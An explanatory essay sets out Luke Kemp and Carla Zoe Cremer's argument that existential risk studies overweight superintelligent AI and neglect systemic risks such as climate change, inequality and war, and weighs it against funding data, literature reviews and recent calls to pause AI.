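# Luke Kemp's argument that existential risk studies overweight AI and neglect systemic risk

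## Luke Kemp and the field under criticism

Luke Kemp researches societal collapse and global catastrophe and is affiliated with the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Existential risk studies is the field concerned with human extinction and global catastrophe and how to prevent them. Kemp argues that it puts too much weight on speculative single hazards, especially superintelligent AI, and neglects how climate change, inequality, war and weak institutions combine, though Kemp does not dismiss danger from AI. Kemp wrote much of the argument with Carla Zoe Cremer, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the two first set it out.

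Kemp has a doctorate in international relations from the Australian National University and has advised the World Health Organization and other international institutions. Kemp has published the argument in stages. Cremer and Kemp (2021), *Democratising Risk*, a preprint to which the two contributed equally, attacked the field's founding framework. In 2022 Kemp led "Climate Endgame", a paper on the worst cases of climate change. The preprint became a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024), *Democratising Risk*, with its opening sections almost unchanged and a new list of highlights at the front. *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp's history of societal collapse, appeared in 2025. Kemp has also made the case in interviews before and after the book, including *Existential Risks*, an episode of The Great Simplification, a podcast on energy and society. The episode covered AI among other subjects, and its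 show notes link to the public statement on extinction risk from AI, material on fossil fuel companies' use of AI to extract more, and a proposal to automate the American nuclear response.

### How the field began

Fear of a man-made end to humanity is older than existential risk studies. Atomic scientists gave warnings after the Second World War, and Bertrand Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament protested in the streets. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review Kemp co-authored, dates the separate study of these risks to the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. A 2008 volume he edited with Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into use, and in a 2013 paper he argued that reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

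Institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere followed, as did popular books. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of the field's founding texts. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, presented the subject to general readers and assessed hazards one by one, estimating the risk from each.

Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to gauge how far Bostrom's early papers still shape the field. By May 2021, his 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, one of the few to propose another way of thinking about the subject, had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers did have a head start of sixteen and five years. Better evidence of his influence is that later authors kept his definition, or something close to it.

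### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in the wider definitions of Bostrom and Ord, of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. The second half of that definition causes the trouble. Bostrom's 2002 wording covers any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and the 2013 paper spells out four ways this could happen:

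- Humanity dies out before it reaches "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature".
- It never reaches that level, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off.
- It gets there, but in a form that is flawed beyond repair.
- It gets there and comes to ruin before making full use of what it has.

The definition of existential catastrophe includes levelling off. Cremer and Kemp point out that a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years, without major technological progress, would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe, and so would a humanity that nuclear war wiped out next year. They write that treating the two as morally equivalent would probably strike many people as counterintuitive. This charge goes further than the definition, which puts both outcomes in the same category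 but doesn't imply that they are equally bad. But the definition does contain a view about what humanity is for, and a reader who rejects that view has no reason to accept the category.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide loss, often defined as a tenth of the population or more, whether or not it leads to extinction. Jehn and colleagues prefer this term for the whole field, partly because authors also write of the "existential risk" to a patient or an industry, whereas "global catastrophic risk" has kept one meaning.

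A hazard is the thing that causes harm, such as an eruption, a pathogen or a dangerous AI system. Researchers who study ordinary disasters usually also ask who or what is in the way of the hazard (exposure) and why it would hurt them (vulnerability). For example, an eruption that is a nuisance to a country with full granaries causes famine in a country without them. Liu and colleagues brought this division into the study of global catastrophe in 2018, and Kemp's 2022 climate paper used it with a fourth part, how people respond.

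Systemic risk is the risk that one disruption spreads through connected systems and makes them fail together. For example, a bad harvest can lead to export bans, which raise prices elsewhere and bring down governments that were already weak. The danger comes from the connections as much as from the first shock. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Kemp and colleagues (2025) try to combine research on systemic risk with the study of worst cases. They argue that features of the global system as a whole add to the risk of catastrophe.

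### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the framework that they attack the techno-utopian approach, and they rest it on three pillars.

The first, transhumanism, holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form, whether as modified humans, cyborgs or digital minds. Its supporters expect such beings to have longer and richer lives than ours. Bostrom thinks that permanently preventing this kind of change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

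The arithmetic comes from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, regardless of who has it or when they live. On this view, a happy person who might exist in a million years counts for as much as one alive today, and more happy people are better than fewer.

The third pillar is strong longtermism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly; the strong form says we should often base what we do now on them. Its defenders usually argue from expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, which is large here because so many people could live in the future. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Bostrom estimates 10³⁸ simulated minds per century if our descendants settle the local supercluster of galaxies and turn its matter into computers.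 On the low-end estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of 10¹⁰ lives, or ten billion, more than everyone now living. On the larger estimates, almost any reduction in extinction risk, however slight or uncertain, outweighs almost any good one could do for people today.

Together, the pillars imply that a technologically mature future could hold enormous value, that losing it would be an existential catastrophe, and that there is therefore an overwhelming duty to prevent that loss, by exceptional actions if necessary. Cremer and Kemp's worry about such actions is a large part of their case.

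Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real examples match only in part. They grant that not every publication in this tradition supports every element, and compare the term to "capitalism", which describes countries that differ considerably. But they maintain that the most widely read works, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, share many of the elements and the general vision of the future.

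Treating these views as a package is legitimate, but a criticism of the package applies to a particular author only as far as that author relies on the part being criticised, as Cremer and Kemp accept in a note. They also accept that other moral theories give reasons to fear extinction, such as a duty to future generations, but they doubt that those theories support strong longtermism. Someone could therefore reject all three pillars and still put AI first because they think it likely to kill people who are alive now.

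### How much of the field is about AI?

Kemp's complaint also depends on AI taking up an outsized share of the field. Funding is the easier part to measure. In a note to their preprint, Cremer and Kemp listed some of the technology fortunes that fund the field's institutions, including those of Elon Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. They also added up the grants of Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. As of 1 December 2021, it had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received 59% of the combined total, though Cremer and Kemp noted that some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

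Those figures are out of date because Open Philanthropy's giving has grown greatly. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and the recent figures below come from its late 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | All grants up to 1 December 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $196 million | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (expected for the full year) |
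| Biosecurity | $99 million | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million (so far) |

The first column is a running total and the others cover single years, so the proportions can be compared but the amounts can't. By the end of 2021, the funder had given about two dollars for AI for every dollar for biosecurity. In both 2024 and 2025, it gave more than five. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, more than in the whole of 2025 and more than Cremer and Kemp's three totals combined. The funder says it is spending this much because it thinks AI able to transform the world may arrive within a few years.

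Biosecurity grants also doubled in 2025, so they were not cut to fund AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at around $1 billion, so roughly a third went to AI. The rest includes global health and farm animal welfare. AI's share is rising, though, because AI grants more than doubled that year while total giving grew by over 50%, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Other donors are also shifting toward AI. The bulletin projects $350 million for AI safety in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation.

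Publications are harder to count, because someone has to decide which ones belong to the field. Jehn and colleagues selected them by search term in a review posted on the preprint site EGUsphere in December 2024 and published in *Earth System Dynamics* in July 2025. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then linked documents that cite the same works, a technique known as bibliographic coupling. They gave less weight to shared references that many other documents also cited, so that a few famous works would not link everything. Software grouped the linked documents into clusters. The team read titles and abstracts, removed clusters on other subjects, such as illness, and kept ten clusters containing 1,105 documents.

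Output had risen from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually accounts for around a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change "a close second", and nearly all the other clusters include some discussion of AI. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. The team found no document focused directly on great power conflict as a global catastrophic risk, and surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse. By contrast, an earlier study by Boyd and Wilson, which the review cites, found that 69% of mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war.

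A quarter is a large share for one hazard, but it doesn't show that AI has taken over the field, and the figure comes from a team that includes the field's best-known critic. The method misses much technical work on AI safety, which researchers post on forums and never send to journals. It misses even more work on nuclear war and climate, because large research communities were studying both long before the term "existential risk" came into use and see no need for it. The data also stop in mid-2024, before the steepest rise in AI funding. Jehn and colleagues ask for more work on other topics and say explicitly that they do not want less on AI.

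AI leads narrowly in the literature, where the charge of neglect fits war and ecosystems much better than it fits climate change. In the largest funder's grants for catastrophic risk, AI is far ahead, and the gap has widened since Kemp and Cremer first complained of it. This funding may in time change what is published. Florian Jehn, the review's lead author, wrote in a comment on a forum summary of the review (2025), *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, that its publication felt "a bit like a requiem to the field", because so much of the funding now went to AI that other groups were running out of money. Jehn's example was ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster and was cutting a large part of its programmes. Jehn works there and so has a stake, but the cuts were real, and ALLFED's subject, how a shock to the food supply becomes a global catastrophe,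 is close to the kind of research Kemp wants more of.

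## Why Kemp thinks AI gets too much weight

Cremer and Kemp argue that AI gets so much weight because of how researchers in the field decide what counts as an existential risk. They make this argument in the middle of *Democratising Risk*, and the passages on AI are the same in the 2021 preprint and the 2024 chapter.

### The search for one hazard that kills everyone

Cremer and Kemp argue that when researchers ask whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself, AI often ranks above climate change because there is less evidence to limit what they can imagine. Anyone who thinks warming will kill every last person has to say how hot the planet will get, how quickly, and what will happen to people in the coolest places, and climate scientists can check each claim. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so critics have much less to check and can't rule out whatever abilities a writer gives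 it. Cremer and Kemp also argue that researchers who search for a single hazard that could kill everyone will produce "science fiction".

Cremer and Kemp's best support comes from Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, but calls the case for this "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", a remark Cremer and Kemp quote in a note. Ord responds to this worry by arguing that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids. He also thinks the views of AI researchers can help us judge how speculative the case is, so he draws on a survey of machine learning researchers. Cremer and Kemp doubt that we can learn from such a survey whether AI is an existential risk, and they take the strong disagreement among experts as a sign of how little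 anyone knows.

The same way of thinking can make climate change look safer than it is. Cremer and Kemp cite a Google Doc and a Vox article from 2019 that concluded climate change is not an existential risk. They argue that adding up the predicted effects of warming and asking whether the total kills everyone ignores how those effects could combine with a war, a weak government or another disaster. They would rather ask how much a process raises the overall chance of human extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes. They would ask the same about AI, which they say the main texts treat as a single hazard even though it could lead to disaster by many routes, some much less direct than others.

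This explains how a bias toward AI could arise, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. No technology has a track record before it exists. Kemp came close to saying so on The Great Simplification (2025), when he said that a researcher in the 1950s would have worried only about nuclear weapons, while his colleagues now also study AI, engineered pandemics and climate change, and people may yet invent something worse. A rule that ranked hazards lower for lack of data would have ranked the atomic bomb lower in 1930. The sensible response is to treat detailed stories about AI as tentative, and to stop counting the quality of climate research in climate change's favour. Researchers also have far more AI to examine than they did in 2021, although Cremer and Kemp still described the risk in their 2024 chapter as resting on assumptions about "a system that has never been built".

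### Direct risks and risk factors

In 2002 Bostrom called the great disasters of history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them had changed humanity's long-term prospects. Ord is more moderate. He thinks some spending is worthwhile on catastrophes that could not end humanity themselves but could make its end more likely. He calls these risk factors, and war between great powers is one. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, is a direct risk, and direct risks get priority.

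Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies or the Earth well enough to draw this line. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and demographers keep getting population growth wrong even though they know all the essential variables. They write that whether a single catastrophe can change the course of humanity is one of the great unanswered questions of history.

Two of their examples show how much depends on circumstances:

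- **Volcanoes.** Ord concentrates on supervolcanoes. But a much smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it struck infrastructure on which the rest of the world depends.
- **Cooling the planet.** Governments could spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, which seems to pose no direct threat on a global scale. But if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had been masking would arrive all at once. Climate researchers call this "termination shock".

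Even the word "direct" is imprecise, and Cremer and Kemp suppose that it covers effects up to three or four steps removed. An AI trying to kill everyone would still need laboratories, weapons or people willing to do what it asked, and how easily it got them would depend on the society around it.

But if nobody can trace the effects of a catastrophe through society over the long run, nobody can show that inequality or weak institutions add much to the risk of extinction either. Cremer and Kemp do think that some long trends are knowable, and they cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that inequality within countries keeps rising until state collapse, pandemic, revolution or mass warfare reduces it. That doesn't show that inequality makes extinction more likely. Their argument is a good reason to blur the line between risks and risk factors, but not to rank the risk factors higher.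 They recommend a lower threshold for what the field considers relevant, which would bring in more subjects without pushing AI out.

### Small probabilities and very large numbers

Longtermist arithmetic can make a hazard a priority even if it almost certainly won't happen. On the low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives. That is ten times as much as a project certain to save a billion people from famine.

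But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. If the true figure were one in ten billion, the same project would be worth only a million lives, and the famine project would be worth a thousand times as much. Few people have any feel for the difference between those two probabilities, and there are no past human extinctions to estimate from. Cremer and Kemp accept that expected value is useful in theory, but they object that the field relies on it exactly where probabilities are least certain, and that putting numbers on personal guesses and moral preferences makes them look scientific.

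Cremer and Kemp also raise Pascal's mugging, a problem from a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger tells Pascal that he is a wizard and will grant him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is nearly sure this is a lie, but he gives it a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. His expected gain is a thousand happy days, which is worth more than a wallet, so he should hand it over. If Pascal is more sceptical than that, the stranger only has to promise more. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that we should follow this reasoning wherever it leads. Cremer and Kemp grant that fanaticism has serious defenders, but they know of no practical and consistent way to deal with the problem.

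They suggest a simple threshold of plausibility that a hazard would have to meet before it received much of the field's money and attention, but they don't say where to set it. Elsewhere in the paper they define "plausible" as consistent with our background knowledge. The wizard fails by that standard because we have good reason to think there is no magic, but AI that surpasses us would pass because it contradicts nothing we know.

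People who work on AI usually reply that the danger is far too likely to be a Pascal's mugging. Cremer and Kemp had heard this from several researchers by 2021, and answered that it helps only in the case of AI, and only if the estimates are reliable. Very high estimates have since become public. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a safety researcher leaving Anthropic had given that estimate for the next ten years. If it is right, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is over 800 million, so the case for concern doesn't depend on counting future generations. The Pascal's mugging objection therefore applies to people who put AI catastrophe first despite thinking it very unlikely, while any dispute with people who think it likely has to be about the estimate.

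High estimates of extinction risk do lower the value of reducing it, though. The philosopher David Thorstad sees a tension between thinking that extinction is likely and thinking that the future is astronomically valuable, as the forum post *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk* explains. For example, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If humanity faced a one in six chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to survive about five more. At roughly ten billion births a century, that makes fifty billion future people, so reducing the risk by one in a million would be worth 50,000 lives instead of ten billion. Longtermists can get the larger number back by assuming that the risk will fall steeply after a "time of perils", but they then have to defend that assumption.

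### Building safe AI or stopping

By the field's own estimates, almost all the danger comes from technology. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for extinction from natural hazards, a tiny part of Ord's total estimate of one in six. They ask why researchers who believe this so rarely discuss stopping the dangerous technologies. *The Precipice* recommends dealing with AI through research into aligned AI, meaning AI that shares human values. A 2021 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made the same recommendation to British policymakers. Cremer and Kemp would have liked to see moratoria, transparency measures and surveys of what citizens want.

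Cremer and Kemp attribute the omission to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Some hold stronger versions of this belief than others. Bostrom conjectured that unless technological development stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Others think military and economic competition more or less guarantees that someone will build any technology that confers a large advantage. Many effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, merely doubt that trying to stop a technology is a good use of effort. All three views lead to much the same advice, which is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. Cremer and Kemp point out that people would have to know years ahead which technologies will be dangerous,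 and then adjust the pace of each one across the world. They don't see why that should be easier than a ban.

Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as evidence that bans can work. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed research into them. The parallel with AI is weak, because weather weapons were unreliable and nobody was making a fortune from them. Biology is a better comparison, because existential risk scholars are often willing to stop dangerous research there, such as experiments that make pathogens more infectious. Cremer and Kemp suspect that AI gets gentler treatment because the techno-utopian future depends on it. That is a guess about motives, but the difference does need explaining.

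Their other explanation is that the techno-utopian approach rules out stopping, because it treats a failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. That reasoning rules out a permanent stop but not a long pause. In "Astronomical Waste", one of the papers that Cremer and Kemp treat as founding the approach, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepted all three pillars could therefore favour halting AI for centuries. The obstacle is the separate belief that a halt can't be achieved.

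Kemp was blunter in the 2025 interview, complaining that AI companies carry on with work they say could cause human extinction, while surveys suggest that the public doesn't want them to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). Kemp would no more work for OpenAI than for Shell, and rejected the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, which applies technological determinism to one person's choices. When the host, Nate Hagens, objected that decent people work for such companies, Kemp answered that being decent at home did not make up for it. Kemp takes the dangers of AI seriously, wanting tighter limits on it than Ord recommended in 2020, but also wants it to take up less of the field's attention.

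However, the charge of determinism soon became out of date as a description of people who worry about AI. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put their hope in "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The safety researcher David Krueger wants governments to enforce international limits on what AI can do, and has suggested that the world stop making advanced AI chips, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. The case for prohibition also has support from within the security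 establishment. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

Politicians and AI companies followed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI (Reason, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", November 2026). It has not become law. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes this line with some scorn in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) and calls the idea "nonrational". On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards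 (The Next Web, "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", November 2026).

These events count against Cremer and Kemp's picture of the field, since some of the people calling loudest for a halt come from the tradition they criticise. But the events also support a point that mattered more to Cremer and Kemp, that stopping was an option worth discussing. It is still unknown whether AI development can be stopped. No ban has passed, and the companies' proposals would let development continue more slowly and with more safeguards, which is closer to the approach Cremer and Kemp criticised than to the moratorium they wanted.

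### Fear and emergency powers

Finally, Cremer and Kemp worry that studying extinction could itself cause harm. They call this response risk, the danger created by how people and governments react to a threat. In the preprint, they said that the techno-utopian approach was especially prone to it. According to the highlights added to their chapter in 2024, existential risk studies as a whole "currently poses a high level" of response risk.

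Cremer and Kemp most fear what Kemp calls the "stomp reflex", in which governments use an emergency to tighten their hold on power and hide what they do with it. Kemp had written about it for BBC Future in April 2021. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from Kemp's Cambridge centre, describes that article as a warning that politicians reach for more power in a crisis. Cremer and Kemp give the example of the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and which underpins much of its surveillance network. The closest precedent for such a response to a threat to humanity is nuclear war. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to build a system of military secrecy that Cremer and Kemp think made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer.

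They also cite a 2018 study of natural disasters by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for each disaster's size and severity. The finding is suggestive, but a government losing control of a disaster may well both invoke more powers and have more deaths.

Cremer and Kemp's main example from within the field is Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. He argues that the world might then need strong global governance and policing that stops people before they act. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" can send drones or police to anyone who seems to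 be preparing an attack. Cremer and Kemp don't accept that this is only a thought experiment, because the paper appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, one of which mentions "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom also presented the idea to a large audience in a TED talk.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he says that the strength of the case for such measures depends on how likely it is. He also warns that the same powers could help despots put down rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. Cremer and Kemp make his conditional recommendation sound firmer when they call surveillance and preventive policing his "preferred solution". But they are less concerned with what Bostrom intends than with what a government could do with his argument, and an aspiring autocrat would have little reason to heed the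 caveats. Their examples show governments exploiting fear of terrorism and nuclear war, but none shows a government seizing power because of existential risk studies.

The worry also applies to Kemp's preferred remedy for AI, a worldwide halt, because a halt would need enforcement. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* warns that fear of AI could itself lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. The danger depends on whom the enforcers have to watch. Inspecting chip factories and large data centres would intrude on far fewer people than putting a camera on everyone. It would also put the companies and states building AI under scrutiny, and Cremer and Kemp point out that these are often the ones that run the surveillance. Kemp's next book is about mass surveillance, and Kemp told The Great Simplification that one of its questions is how to get through future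 catastrophes without resorting to such surveillance.

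## Kemp's alternative and the place of AI in it

Kemp would have researchers use a four-part model of risk from climate science and disaster research instead of ranking hazards. The parts are hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. He explained on The Great Simplification that the model includes response because what people do about a threat can limit the damage or make it worse. Cremer and Kemp point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already treats risk this way. They also want researchers to ask how one risk sets off another and which causes contribute to several parts of the model at once.

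Termination shock illustrates what the model adds. It is the sudden warming that would follow if governments stopped spraying particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so governments would have to keep spraying. Suppose they have sprayed for fifty years while emissions continued, and the particles now offset two degrees of warming (the figures are illustrative). Then a huge solar flare knocks out power grids and grounds the spraying aircraft for several years.

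The hazard is the sudden return of those two degrees. Nearly everyone is exposed, since the haze covered the whole planet. People are more vulnerable because farmers have planted crops that suit the cooler climate, and because the flare cut off the electricity many need to pump water or keep food cold. Governments could respond by sharing food and getting the aircraft back in the air, or they could ban food exports and fight over who gets to set the temperature. Someone who assessed the spraying and the flare separately might have thought each was survivable and missed the disaster they could cause together.

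In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call this kind of danger latent risk, which is dormant under some conditions and becomes active under others. Drawing on an earlier analysis that Kemp co-wrote, they suggest that spraying might improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcomes worse than the warming it was meant to offset.

Every link in the model's chain needs its own guess, and nobody has a formula for combining the guesses. Cremer and Kemp concede that such assessments are harder to do, but expect them to be more accurate. They may be right, but the model is only an improvement if there is evidence for each link, because people also arrive at the stories about AI that Cremer and Kemp distrust through a long chain of plausible steps.

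### Climate Endgame

Kemp has applied this thinking most fully to climate change. *Climate Endgame*, which he wrote with ten others, including several well-known climate scientists, examines whether warming could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Kemp and colleagues call the question "dangerously underexplored". A text-mining study that Kemp co-wrote found that IPCC reports underrepresented warming of 3 °C or more relative to its likelihood. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or systemic risk. By 2022 the IPCC had published fourteen special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues attribute this neglect to climate scientists' habit of avoiding drama and to the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, which they say drew research towards low levels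 of warming.

They give four reasons to think that warming could become a global catastrophe:

- Climate change played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- It could pile up stresses, such as lost land, food shortages and economic damage, until several systems failed together.
- It could leave people unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

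They expect the main killers to be famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and other animals.

When Kemp and his coauthors wrote, the world was on course for between 2.1 and 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. The best estimate was 2.1 °C if countries kept all their long-term promises. Even if we knew future emissions exactly, we wouldn't know how much warming they would cause. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 3 °C, with an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C.

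According to the paper, about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, and around two billion could by 2070 if emissions and population growth are fairly high. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Neither figure is an estimate of deaths, and Kemp and colleagues don't estimate how likely collapse or extinction is. They want research that would make a rough estimate possible, and an IPCC special report on the subject.

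Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such scenarios, but thought that Kemp and colleagues understated how much attention catastrophe already gets, citing RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario in IPCC reports. They also warned against exaggerating the likelihood of calamity. Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides can be partly right, because a scientist can run a climate model on very high emissions without asking what the heat would do to a weak government or a country at war, which is the question Kemp most wants answered.

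In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga also thought research on extreme climate risks was necessary, but feared it would make climate change look unsolvable and leave people hopeless. They wanted communities to help work out solutions. Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that democratic climate action and the study of extreme risks "are not in tension".

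### Risk from the system as a whole

In 2025 Arnscheidt, Kemp and ten colleagues extended this approach from climate change to global catastrophe in general. They argue that most of the hazards people now worry about, including climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI, come from within the world's economic and political system. They also add amplification to the model, the process by which a shock does far more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

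They think the world has become more vulnerable because of three trends. Countries are more closely connected, which helps them make up for small shortages but lets large failures spread. They compare this to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. The world has also become less diverse, so it depends on a few staple grains from a few countries and companies. And most people now need advanced technology to stay alive, above all the machinery and fertiliser of industrial farming.

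AI is a hazard in this account because companies and governments have commercial and political reasons to develop it quickly. It could also make people more vulnerable if farming comes to depend on it. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that AI could contribute to a catastrophe well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, by destabilising economies or adding to biological and nuclear risks. They hold particular organisations responsible as well as the system, citing Kemp's earlier argument that a few "agents of doom" create these hazards in pursuit of power and profit. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead AI development.

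The framework helps researchers find dangers that a list of hazards would leave out. But it doesn't measure them, and Arnscheidt and colleagues say that it isn't a complete causal model. They make a good case that trade networks and fragile food supplies belong in the study of catastrophe, but the framework doesn't show whether the next million dollars should go to grain reserves or to AI safety.

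### Inequality and the fall of states

Kemp's case for including inequality rests largely on history. *Goliath's Curse* is about what most people call civilisations. Kemp regards that word as propaganda and prefers "Goliath", meaning a society made up of dominance hierarchies, which are rankings enforced by violence. Rome was a Goliath, with masters above slaves, men above women and rich above poor.

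Kemp told The Great Simplification that Goliaths arose where three conditions held. People depended on resources that others could easily see, steal and store; a small group could monopolise the best weapons; and geography made it hard to leave. Grain is the best example of such a resource, because it ripens in plain view and keeps for years. Kemp says farming in Papua New Guinea is about as old as in Egypt, but Papua New Guineans grew bananas, yams and taro, which soon rot, and they never formed a state.

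The curse is that Goliaths weaken themselves. The rich use their wealth to gain power and their power to gain more wealth, so inequality grows. Ordinary people get poorer, corruption spreads, and a growing elite fights over a limited number of high positions, an idea Kemp takes from the historian Peter Turchin. Rulers look further afield for new land and wealth, which take more and more resources to win. Eventually the society faces a war, drought or disease that it could once have survived. In the four-part model, inequality has made the society more vulnerable.

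Inequality also worsens the response to a threat, because the few people who make the decisions are protected from the danger and benefit from the status quo. Kemp's modern example is the fossil fuel companies that spread doubt about climate science. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine studied societies that went through sudden climate shifts, such as a cold period in late antiquity, and found that the more inclusive ones coped better. Kemp also cites a large study of modern natural disasters, which found that more democratic states and states with more capacity to act were more resilient. But democracies also tend to be richer, so it is hard to know how much of their resilience is due to democracy.

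The ecologist Marten Scheffer led a study, with Kemp as a co-author, of whether states grow weaker with age. The team used MOROS (short for "mortality of states"), a database of when states began and ended and the reasons scholars have suggested for their fall. Kemp says it started with roughly 440 states. The team found that a state's risk of ending rose over about its first 200 years and stayed high after that.

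This fits Kemp's account, but it would also fit other explanations, such as worn-out soil or a bloated bureaucracy. Also, only a small share of the state endings in the database were collapses, which Kemp defines as several structures of power, such as the government and the economy, falling apart together.

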